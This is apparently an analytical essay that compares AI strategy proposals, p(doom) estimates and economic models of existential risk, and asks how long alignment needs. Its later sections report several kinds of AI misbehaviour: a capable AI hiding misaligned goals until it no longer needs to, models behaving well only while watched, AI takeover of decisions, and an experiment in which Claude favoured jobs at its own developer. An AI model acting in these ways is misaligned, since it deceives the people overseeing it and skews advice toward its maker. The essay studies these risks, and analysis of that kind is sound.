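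The advice on competitiveness fits badly with the paper's warning that humanity could lose control gradually, through decisions that each seem sensible. In this scenario, companies hand more work to AI because their competitors do, and armed forces come to rely on automated defences because an army without them would lose. Eventually the systems become too important to switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommend that armed forces adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command and control. They want people to keep meaningful control over these systems, but they expect competition to erode that control. MAIM would not help, because no single project would be threatening enough to sabotage.

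### Why they reject an unrestrained race, a moratorium and a monopoly

Superintelligence Strategy criticizes what it calls the hands-off strategy, under which the government would place no requirements on AI companies and would let them sell chips to anyone and publish the weights of advanced models. Supporters of this strategy say that regulation would let China win and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If they are right, giving everyone the same AI would make people less safe.

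*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". Advocates of a moratorium hope that the major powers will all stop development if tests show that an AI has become dangerous, for instance because it can hack computer systems. The paper replies that armed forces want those abilities. It argues that even if governments signed a treaty, without a way to verify it each side would fear that the other was working in secret, and would carry on. It also says that states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them.

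These objections apply to a voluntary halt that nobody can check or enforce. They are much weaker against an agreement with inspectors and penalties, like the one in Plan A. MAIM works somewhat like a moratorium on full-speed automated AI research, with sabotage as the penalty. Superintelligence Strategy says the stalemate may postpone superintelligence, which is also what supporters of a moratorium want.

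The LessWrong critic complains that Superintelligence Strategy treats a "hot war" of hacking and strikes as the default while dismissing a peaceful alternative. That is a little unfair, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. But the critic is right that the paper holds a moratorium to a higher standard than deterrence. It says a moratorium would fail for lack of verification, yet it relies on spies and satellites to reveal a rival's project in time to sabotage it, and these could also help verify a treaty. Detection is easier under MAIM, though, because only the largest projects have to be found, whereas enforcing a complete ban on AI development would mean finding small ones too.

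Superintelligence Strategy argues at greatest length against an American monopoly. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a few months after Aschenbrenner proposed something similar. In the paper's diagram of the possible results, China first decides whether to sabotage the project. If it does, the conflict escalates. If it doesn't, one of the two countries pulls ahead and starts a recursion, in which AI develops better AI. If that country loses control, everyone dies. If it keeps control and gets a decisive weapon, it crushes the other. If it keeps control but gets no such weapon, the conflict still escalates, because it tried to dominate its rival.

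Aschenbrenner hopes for an outcome missing from this diagram, in which the US wins and then offers China safety and a share of the benefits. Superintelligence Strategy argues that China wouldn't wait for the offer, because it would see the project from space and know that it faced either permanent inferiority or an AI that nobody controlled. This is a stronger objection than Deogin's, that Aschenbrenner's project might provoke China into racing harder. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, China wouldn't need to race, because it could sabotage the American project.

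Hendrycks also doubts that the US could gain the lead that Aschenbrenner's plan needs. He told Frazier and colleagues that competition with China had become much closer since people first proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, so nobody could assume that either country would have a substantial lead.

### How much risk they would accept

Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk they could accept, and Compton chose three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead.

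The authors want people's tolerance for losing control of AI to stay near Compton's threshold. They fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was falling behind China. Since

10% / 0.0003% ≈ 33,000,

such officials would be accepting a risk about 33,000 times as large as Compton would.

Taken literally, this threshold would rule out nearly everything anyone has proposed. Kokotajlo gives Plan A a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry it out, which is 50,000 times the threshold. Showing that an AI project met the threshold also seems hard. The physicists could calculate their risk from what they knew about nuclear reactions, but nobody can do that for an intelligence recursion, and informed people's estimates of the danger from AI run from below 1% to above 90%. So anyone who applied the three-in-a-million threshold would have to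 oppose a full-speed recursion for the foreseeable future.

Superintelligence Strategy doesn't claim that governments will hold to the threshold. It says that without coordination, a state's decision to start a recursion will depend on how likely the state thinks it is to lose control. MAIM doesn't enforce the threshold either, because a government would sabotage its rival when it felt threatened enough. It might leave alone a project with a 1% chance of disaster if it didn't expect the project to get far.

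Superintelligence Strategy also leaves room for a slow, supervised recursion. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might allow one much later, under "more agreeable conditions", such as an international project with a clear plan for sharing the benefits.

### What the authors have said about the probability of catastrophe

Hendrycks's best-known estimate is from 2023, when he wrote that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. In the quoted passage, he didn't define doom or give a date by which it would happen.

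Hendrycks gave a lower figure in March 2025. He told Kevin Frazier that there was "more of a strategy now" and that the chance of a catastrophe, or of things going extremely poorly for everyone, was "more like 50-50", compared with "like 80 percent as it was some years ago". He thereby confirmed the older figure himself. He added that he was very uncertain and expected to learn a lot within months.

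| Author | Estimate | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% | About 2021, recalled in 2023 | "p(doom)", with no definition |
| Dan Hendrycks | More than 80% | 2023 | "p(doom)", with no definition |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 50% | March 2025 | A catastrophe, or an extremely poor outcome for everyone |
| Eric Schmidt | None found | | |
| Alexandr Wang | None found | | |

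Superintelligence Strategy, which Schmidt and Wang co-wrote, says that losing control of a full-throttle recursion is highly likely. That estimate is very pessimistic, but it gives no number and applies only if such a recursion happens. It can't be turned into a p(doom) for either of them without knowing how likely they think a recursion is.

### Whether Hendrycks's estimate fits his advice

Hendrycks didn't explain in the interview how his estimate led him to the paper's advice. The best-supported inference is that he sees deterrence as a way to slow everyone down without requiring them to trust each other.

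He told Frazier and colleagues that most of the reduction in risk would come from relations between the US, China and Russia. He expects very little from the companies, which he thinks put at least 90% of their effort into raising money for more computing power. Public pressure, in his view, might at best get them to spend another 1% of their budgets on safety. He doesn't expect them to halt voluntarily, and thinks it hardly matters who runs them, because no chief executive can resist competitive pressure for long.

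If competition is so strong that nobody can stop without falling behind, AI is likely to end badly and asking people to stop is useless. That would explain both Hendrycks's high p(doom) and his rejection of a moratorium. A threat that makes racing pointless might work instead. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. On this reading, Hendrycks was closer to the second group in 2023, and the paper is an attempt to change what governments will do.

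The fall in his estimate might seem to offer a simpler explanation, since someone at 50% has less reason than someone at 80% to demand a halt. But 50% is still an enormous risk, and about ten times the estimate Aschenbrenner gave in 2023. The strategy may also be part of the reason the estimate fell. Suppose Hendrycks thinks catastrophe is 90% likely if somebody runs a full-speed recursion and 10% likely if nobody does. If q is the probability that somebody does, his overall estimate is

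0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q).

This comes to 80% when q is 87.5% and to 50% when q is 50%. So he could have moved from 80% to 50% by becoming more hopeful that governments would deter each other, without changing his mind about alignment. The inputs are made up, and he may have had other reasons. But he mentioned the new strategy immediately before giving the lower figure, which makes this explanation plausible.

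The paper may also be a compromise, and Hendrycks might have asked for more on his own. Its supporters stress the parts that appeal to Washington. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, urges policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* also introduces the paper as an argument about national security, although the newsletter is written for people interested in AI safety.

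I doubt that compromise explains much. In the interview, Hendrycks gave his own reasons for supporting deterrence, nonproliferation and chip factories, and showed no sign of wishing the paper had called for a halt. The three authors also didn't need to agree on a p(doom) to agree on MAIM. As the calculation about China's expected harm shows, people who disagree about alignment can still expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance.

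Superintelligence Strategy's rejection of a moratorium is compatible with a very high p(doom), but its advice on competitiveness is harder to reconcile with one. Building factories to replace Taiwan's would protect the supply of chips but also increase it, and a country with more chips could run a faster recursion if deterrence failed. Davidson raised the same worry about the data centres in Plan A. Hendrycks's best defence is probably that a weak country can't deter anyone, and that if the US lost its chips, it would have less influence over China.

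### What the authors do outside the paper

Wang left Scale AI for Meta a few months after the paper appeared, and leads its AI development in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. This is consistent with the paper, which relies on states to restrain one another and doesn't ask companies to stop. But it seems at odds with Hendrycks's comment to Frazier and colleagues that competition should move away from being first to superintelligence and into robotics, chips and drones. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models. Hendrycks and colleagues object to this for advanced models, so a release goes against their advice if the model could help someone make a weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

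Schmidt invests in AI companies, and the paper's advice could help or hurt such investments. Government spending on chips, drones and military AI would probably benefit many AI companies, but a standoff that postponed superintelligence could hurt those whose value depends on building it. His investments, like Aschenbrenner's fund, are a reason to check the argument carefully.

Hendrycks advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he mentioned when discussing safety testing with Frazier and colleagues. He said that companies should test their models for dangerous uses before release, that this takes about a week, and that safeguards against catastrophic misuse are fairly easy to add. He said a company that thinks otherwise probably doesn't know what it is doing. Helping xAI with such measures fits Superintelligence Strategy's advice on keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists.

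It is less clear that the work does much about the risks behind his p(doom), and he doesn't claim it does. He compared a company with a better safety record to a cigarette brand with a better filter. He told listeners who wanted to help that they should stop pressing AI companies for more safety work and press their governments instead.

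## How a probability of catastrophe bears on the choice to race or slow down

Hendrycks put the probability of catastrophe at more than 80% in 2023, and still at about 50% when he recommended deterrence in March 2025. Kokotajlo, who put it at 70% or more in 2024 and 2025, recommends a treaty. Neither recommendation follows from the estimate alone, because the value of a policy depends on how much it lowers the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% still has a strong reason to slow down if doing so would have few drawbacks and lower the risk to 1%.

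The reason a person expects humanity to survive also matters. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity could survive: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would. They argue that these call for different responses. Suppose two people both give humanity a 70% chance, but she expects scientific obstacles and he expects a ban. His estimate depends on something like a treaty, which would add little to hers.

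### What Kokotajlo's estimates imply about a world without Plan A

Kokotajlo has given enough numbers for a rough calculation. Suppose his overall estimate is 70%. He told 80,000 Hours that the *AI 2040* authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that catastrophe would be about 15% likely even then. If q is the chance of Plan A and x is the risk without it, then

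0.70 = q × 0.15 + (1 − q) × x.

Solving for x at each end of the range gives

(0.70 − 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 73%

(0.70 − 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80 ≈ 84%.

On these figures, Plan A would lower the risk by 58 to 69 percentage points. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely would therefore lower the overall risk by about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which is a lot for a plan that its authors don't expect governments to adopt.

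These figures aren't strictly comparable, though. The 70% is from June 2024 and the others are from July 2026, and Kokotajlo may have changed his mind in between. The 70% was for AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, whereas the 15% was for "total catastrophe", which may include a permanent dictatorship. Using 80% as the overall figure, the top of the range he gave in 2025, raises the risk without Plan A to between 83% and 96%. He has directly said only that loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions. The calculation is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that he believes 73% or 84%.

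### A rule for deciding whether to try

A government that tries to slow down may fail, and may fall behind a rival in the process. Five quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- r is the risk of catastrophe in a race.
- s is the risk under a slowdown that holds.
- a is the chance that an attempted slowdown holds.
- d is the chance of a rival dominating the world that the attempt adds.
- w is how bad that dominance would be compared with catastrophe, so that 1 means equally bad and 0.5 means half as bad.

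If the government races, the expected harm from catastrophe is r. If it tries to slow down, the risk is s when the slowdown holds and r when it doesn't, and the attempt also adds some danger of dominance. The expected harm becomes

a × s + (1 − a) × r + w × d.

This is less than r when

a(r − s) > w × d.

In words, trying is better if the expected fall in the risk of catastrophe is worth more than the added danger of losing to a rival. Here are two examples in which a slowdown has a 20% chance of holding and trying adds a 10% chance of rival dominance:

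| | r | s | a(r − s) | Racing is better if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5% | 2% | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| High risk | 70% | 15% | 0.11 | 1.1 |

In the low-risk case, the government should race if it thinks a rival's dominance would be even 6% as bad as catastrophe. In the high-risk case, it should try to slow down unless it thinks a rival's dominance would be worse than catastrophe, which hardly anyone believes.

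The low-risk case is only an illustration. Aschenbrenner's 5% from 2023 can't serve as his r because it was an overall estimate that included many futures without superintelligence. The high-risk case takes r and s from Kokotajlo, but not a, because his 5% to 20% is the chance that Plan A happens at all. He might think a signed deal would be much more likely to hold. The result is sensitive to a. If a were 5% instead of 20%, racing would be better in the high-risk case once w exceeded about 0.28.

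The examples also use the same d for both people, which favours racing in the high-risk case, because a rival can dominate the world only if it keeps control of its own AI. If trying to slow down adds a 10% chance that China gets to superintelligence first, and racing there has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe whoever does it, then trying to slow down adds only about a 3% chance of Chinese dominance. The threshold for w rises from 1.1 to 3.7. In the low-risk case, the correction changes almost nothing. People who think alignment is hard should therefore also be less afraid of losing the race.

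### What the rule leaves out

The most serious omission is that a failed attempt could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Davidson's worry about Plan A, that companies would pile up data centres during the slowdown and then race with all of them, is a worry of this kind. If f is the risk after a failed attempt, trying is better when

a(r − s) > w × d + (1 − a)(f − r).

In the high-risk example, failed attempts are four times as likely as successful ones, so if failure raised the risk from 70% to 84%, it would cancel the whole benefit, even for someone who didn't mind the rival winning. But f could also be lower than r. Kokotajlo expects even a broken deal to leave behind years of safety research. If that research lowered the risk to 60%, racing would be better only if w exceeded 1.9.

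The rule also assumes that a slowdown either holds or fails, but a deal might last four years and then collapse. It leaves out the danger that the government's own side might use superintelligence to take power. It also leaves out what people would lose by waiting for AI's benefits, which is the subject of the economic models below.

### Which beliefs each recommendation needs

An author's recommendation is consistent with their estimate if the rule supports the recommendation for values of the other quantities that the author could plausibly hold. All three projects pass this test, but for different reasons.

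Aschenbrenner's rejection of an early treaty depends mostly on his low value for a, since he expects countries to cheat. If he agreed with Kokotajlo that r is 70% and s is 15%, but gave a treaty a 1% chance of holding, racing would still be better whenever w exceeded 0.055, with d kept at 0.1. That threshold is almost the same as in the low-risk example, so he could change his mind about alignment and still reject the treaty.

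His wish to beat China also makes sense only if w is high. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about his work, compares the authoritarian control he fears with the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime lasts forever and so ends human potential much as extinction would. That comparison would put w close to 1. With a w of 1 and the low-risk example's other numbers, trying to slow down would be the better choice only if it added less than 0.6 of a percentage point to the chance of rival dominance.

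A low r matters for a different part of Aschenbrenner's plan, which is what the US does once it is comfortably ahead. A rival can't overtake it then during a halt of a few months, so d for such a halt is close to zero. He would use the lead to delay for months, or perhaps a year or two, and then build superintelligence. Going ahead that soon makes sense only if a short delay lowers the risk to a level he can accept. If alignment took a decade, he would need a better reason to continue than fear of China, which by assumption would be well behind.

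*AI 2040* recommends a deal even though it considers one unlikely, which is reasonable if r is much higher than s. The inspections and the threat to new data centres should also help to keep d low. The preference for a slowdown over a complete shutdown depends on a and f, because *AI 2040* expects a shutdown to collapse sooner (a) and to produce less safety research before it does (f).

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors treat *r* as high for a full-speed intelligence recursion and *a* as near zero for a moratorium. When *a* is zero, the left side of the rule is zero however high *r* is, so a treaty isn't worth any added danger of losing. The race is still very dangerous, so they need another way to stop it.

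Deterrence is attractive to someone in this position because it doesn't need the rival's consent. Let m be the chance that the threat of sabotage prevents a full-speed recursion, and let e be the expected harm from the fighting it might cause, measured on the same scale as w. Deterrence is better than racing when

m(r − s) > w × d + e.

If r is 70%, s is 15% and m is 30%, the left side is 0.165. A treaty with a 1% chance of holding would give 0.0055, one-thirtieth as much. These inputs are invented, but they show how someone can be terrified of AI, dismiss a moratorium and recommend threats without contradiction. The assumption worth questioning is that m is so much larger than a.

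| Recommendation | Work | Belief it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an early treaty | *Situational Awareness* | Low a |
| Make sure China doesn't win | *Situational Awareness* | High w |
| Build superintelligence after a short delay | *Situational Awareness* | Low r once the US has a lead |
| Seek a verified slowdown | *AI 2040* | r much higher than s |
| Prefer a slowdown to a shutdown | *AI 2040* | Low a for a shutdown |
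| Threaten sabotage instead of seeking a moratorium | *Superintelligence Strategy* | High r, with a near zero |

### How much risk economic growth could justify

AI might make people much richer and healthier, which the rule above leaves out. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits.

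In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but every year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with another rise in income, so at some point they should stop. Jones finds that they should stop when

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

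He puts the left side at about 6 for Americans today, because standard estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 a person each year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until the left side reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, so society should never switch it on.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When risk aversion is 2, well-being can't rise above a certain level however much people consume,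 and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. This is closer to how the authors of the three works think about superintelligence. The table gives the largest risk worth taking, depending on whether AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model:

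| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people are already fairly close to the most wellbeing that wealth can give them. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because their benefit isn't capped in this way. The 15% risk Kokotajlo gives for Plan A would be far too high in this model if AI only made people rich, but acceptable if it also doubled their lifespans.

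These limits apply to a choice between AI and no AI ever. A slowdown only postpones the benefits, so much less is lost. Jones doesn't calculate the loss from a delay, but it can be worked out from his equations. With risk aversion of 2, waiting ten years for infinite consumption loses about 2% of the total value of the future, or about 6% if AI would also have halved the death rate. A slowdown sure to cut the risk from 70% to 15% would gain many times more than it lost. One that cut it from 5% to 2% would be barely worthwhile if AI only raised consumption, and a mistake if AI also halved the death rate. So someone who thinks the risk in a race is low has a reasonable argument against a ten-year slowdown, even leaving aside competition with China.

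A forum post called *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model to examine how long society should pause before using AI. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version favours some pause in certain cases. Another extension, *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, points out that calculations like these assume society can decide collectively, which its author calls "a big if!" Jones's model makes this assumption, since its planner has no rivals. Jones adds that investment in safety might lower the risk during a delay, and that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although his model treats the two as equivalent. Both points would favour more caution.

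### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result than Jones. They consider transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth can explode only if this AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. In their calculations, the economy grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover. Their main example uses 30% growth with a takeover and risk aversion of 1.5. In that case, they find that society should accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

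That is about one-fiftieth of Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, and it would rule out every strategy in the three works. But it depends heavily on an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner's published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. At that level, a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Using Jones's 6 in the same example raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Risk aversion matters even more, since raising it from 1 to 2 in Growiec and Prettner's own results lowers the acceptable risk from 45% to about 1 in 87,000. They acknowledge this sensitivity and advise caution in using the results.

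Their case for spending more on safety is more robust. With risk aversion of 1, they find that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. No one can simply pay to remove the risk, but the figure suggests that the world could spend far more on alignment before the expense became a good reason to stop.

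Growiec and Prettner also split p(doom) into steps. Let p1 be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it then takes over, p3 that it is misaligned from the start, and p4 that an aligned system later goes wrong and can't correct its goals. Then

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. It is also about 20% if transformative AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of early misalignment and a 50% chance of going wrong later. The second estimate depends on people staying in charge. If a race made takeover certain, p(doom) would rise to 65% in the second case but only to 37.5% in the first. Growiec and Prettner also fit numbers to the estimates of Hendrycks and Kokotajlo, but they warn readers not to attribute those numbers to either man.

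Kokotajlo would probably reject Growiec and Prettner's assumption that explosive growth requires a takeover. In *AI 2040*, the economy grows by about 85% a year while people stay in control. If that is possible, society can have most of the growth without taking the gamble that Growiec and Prettner describe.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Aschenbrenner also addressed this question as an economist in his essay *The Risks of Stagnation*. He argued that humanity may have become advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to care sufficiently about safety, and that if growth stopped, people would remain at that dangerous stage until something killed them.

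Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the simplest version of their model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, so the total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. If a dangerous stretch of development carries a 1% yearly risk and takes 40 years, humanity has about a 67% chance of getting through it. If technology advances twice as fast, the stretch takes 20 years and the chance rises to 82%.

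This works only if the danger eventually fades. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed. Either way, in this version, going faster never lowers humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

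They then add to the model a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. A richer society gives up more, because extra consumption matters less to it and it has a better future to protect. The yearly risk can therefore rise and later fall as technology advances, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. That version linked risk to consumption, but the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The newer version links risk directly to technology, and its authors think this avoids the objection.

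The paper is still not an argument for racing to superintelligence. Its simplest result assumes that every technology relevant to safety speeds up together, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protective measures improve at their own fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. In this example, humanity has some chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly enough, but none if it advances faster. An intelligence explosion might well resemble this example, because AI could improve much faster than governments can write rules or people can check alignment research.

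The result also weakens when the danger comes from developing a technology. If each new AI system carries a fixed chance of disaster, building the same systems sooner doesn't change the total risk. Rushing could increase that risk if developers learn from each system before building the next. Much of the danger Kokotajlo describes comes from developing AI.

The government in the model doesn't fear a foreign rival either. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. In that case, wealth wouldn't bring the safety that the model predicts. The authors allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough, and a race between superpowers could be one.

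Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Plan A is compatible with that, because it would slow AI down compared with an intelligence explosion, but technology and the economy would still advance faster than they ever have. The paper is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but a much weaker one against taking ten more years to build superintelligence.

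### Whether the numbers are too soft for this

Someone might object that none of these calculations should influence a government, because the inputs are guesses. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". Nobody has measured a, d or w, and a person who wants to race could choose values that favor racing. Putting guesses into an equation can also make them seem better supported than they are.

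The objection is right about exact results. No government should race because it put w at 0.07 and the threshold was 0.06. But some comparisons survive quite large errors. If a rival's dominance would be as bad as catastrophe, so that w is 1, the rule says to try when

a / d > 1 / (r − s).

If the risk of catastrophe is 5% in a race and 2% under a slowdown, an attempt to slow down is worth making only if it is more than 33 times as likely to hold as to hand a rival dominance. If the risks are 70% and 15%, it has to be about twice as likely. An adviser may be able to judge which of these thresholds a deal would meet even without knowing whether its chance of holding is 10% or 30%.

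The rule also helps show what two people disagree about. If one of them thinks no deal with China could hold, arguing about p(doom) won't bring them closer to agreeing on a treaty, because no value of r would change that person's mind. The same is true if one of them thinks extra time wouldn't make alignment more likely to succeed. They would do better to argue about verification in the first case and alignment research in the second.

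## Whether alignment can be solved in the time each plan allows

Slowing down helps only if researchers can use the extra time to align superintelligence. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks all expect AI systems to do much of that research. They disagree about when people could trust the results, and so about how long a delay has to be. Only Kokotajlo has said roughly how much time he thinks alignment needs:

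| Author or work | Time alignment needs | Time the plan provides |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | No figure | An intelligence explosion of perhaps a year, plus delays shorter than the US lead |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Two or three months, with luck | A few months |
| Kokotajlo, for Plan A | Probably more than a year, perhaps more than a decade | About ten years, which governments can extend |
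| Hendrycks and colleagues | No figure | A standoff of unknown length |

### Why Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead could be enough

Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade's progress in a year. If they worked as fast on alignment, his six-month halt would produce as much progress as five years of research at today's pace, but he isn't sure they would. He explains in the *Superalignment* section of Situational Awareness that it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become more trustworthy, so automated research might advance capability much faster than alignment.

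People would also have to trust the automated researchers before relying on them. Aschenbrenner thinks the first of these systems will already be superhuman in some fields, because AI abilities are uneven, but that their designs will still resemble today's. He compares supervising them to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD, and supervising a true superintelligence to a first grader supervising that person.

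Aschenbrenner has some evidence that people can supervise models somewhat smarter than themselves. It takes him months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. Models trained to behave well using ratings of their English answers also tend to behave well in French and Spanish, which suggests that training can carry over to cases nobody checked. But he admits that GPT-3 could not reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving. AI assistants might also be little help if a model had invented the equivalent of quantum physics and its supervisors knew only Newtonian physics.

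Aschenbrenner therefore sets no fixed schedule. He wants developers to have extremely high confidence in their methods before each large increase in capability, and to treat the decision to proceed as seriously as one to launch a military operation. His plan works if the total length of the pauses this requires is shorter than the American lead.

### Why Kokotajlo thinks months are not enough

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment would probably take more than a year. His main reason is that a very capable AI that realised its goals were not the ones its developers intended might hide this until it no longer needed to. Engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail and fixing it, but that doesn't work for a failure they discover too late.

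Aschenbrenner agrees that a model might learn to behave well only while people are watching, but he is much more hopeful about detecting this behavior. He thinks researchers can probably build something like an AI lie detector without fundamental breakthroughs in understanding neural networks, though he worries that such tools may stop working on vastly superhuman systems.

Kokotajlo gave an example of a small failure that is easy to miss. In a recent experiment, researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help someone choose between a better-paid job and one they felt more passionate about. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job if it was at Anthropic than if it was at OpenAI, and more likely to offer papers that supported the recommendation. The researchers found this by changing the employer and comparing the answers, but someone reading a single conversation would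 probably have missed it. An AI that was deliberately hiding something would be harder to catch this way, since it might recognise the experiment.

His second reason is that he expects repeated halts and restarts. Several new kinds of AI may come between current systems and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and any of them could go wrong.

The third is that safety measures take time. He compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. For instance, if a safe AI needs more computing power to train, the training run will take longer. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

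These delays add up. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take 12 months at full speed, developers halt three times for four months each, and safety measures make the remaining work take half as long again. The total delay is

3 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 18 months.

The numbers are made up, but they show that delays from restarts and safety work don't rule out Aschenbrenner's plan. Eighteen months would fit within the two-year lead he hopes for, but not within a two-month lead. Hidden failures are a bigger problem for the plan, because developers who missed one wouldn't know they needed a fourth halt.

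Kokotajlo also asked when anyone had ever solved a problem this deep in three months. This argument is weaker, because nobody has ever had millions of automated researchers working on such a problem.

### How much of the work people would have to do

Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if only people did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion AIs could finish in a few years if they were as good as human researchers, honestly trying to help and thinking 100 times as fast. Developers would spend most of the rest of the decade getting to that point. His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

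A simple calculation shows how two people who both believe in automated research can still disagree about the time it needs. Let W be the number of years that people would need on their own, f the share of the work that AIs can do without waiting for people, and s how much faster the AIs do it. The total time is

W × (1 − f) + W × f / s.

Suppose W is 30 years and s is 100:

| Share of the work AIs can do alone (f) | Total time |
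|---|---|
| 99% | 7 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years |
| 70% | 9.2 years |

Someone who believes the first row could accept Aschenbrenner's plan, while someone who believes the last would want something like Plan A. Faster AIs would make little difference to that choice. At 90%, even infinitely fast ones would leave three years of human work. (The calculation assumes that people and AIs take turns. If they could work at the same time, everything would go somewhat faster.)

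The size of f depends mostly on how much people have to check. When a person can read a transcript and see whether the AI misbehaved, developers know what to fix. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that nobody can do this reliably for a system smarter than they are.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI that did the work. People normally do some of both. A patient who can't follow a medical study may still trust it because of who ran it. But with automated alignment research, judging the AI means judging whether it is aligned, which is much of what the research was supposed to establish. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could mislead evaluators by producing a convincing argument with a mistake in it.

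Checking that an AI is aligned matters even if the research succeeds. Lifland points out in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the company in the slowdown ending succeeded but didn't have time to be sure it had. Part of Plan A's decade would be spent gaining that confidence, so even someone who thinks alignment is easy might want the extra time.

### The condition that Superintelligence Strategy sets

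Because Hendrycks and colleagues see control as a continuing process, they don't estimate how long alignment would take. During a recursion, they would restrict what the AIs can do, cut them off from the outside world, monitor them constantly and have AIs work on better safeguards. They also want thorough human review as a last check, although it would slow the whole process to human speed. In the calculation above, they would deliberately keep f low.

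Superintelligence Strategy sets conditions for automated AI research instead of a date. The research should be slow, internationally supervised and held to a risk near Compton's threshold. The standoff until then is not meant to last for decades, and the hope is that economic growth and better relations between the great powers will end it.

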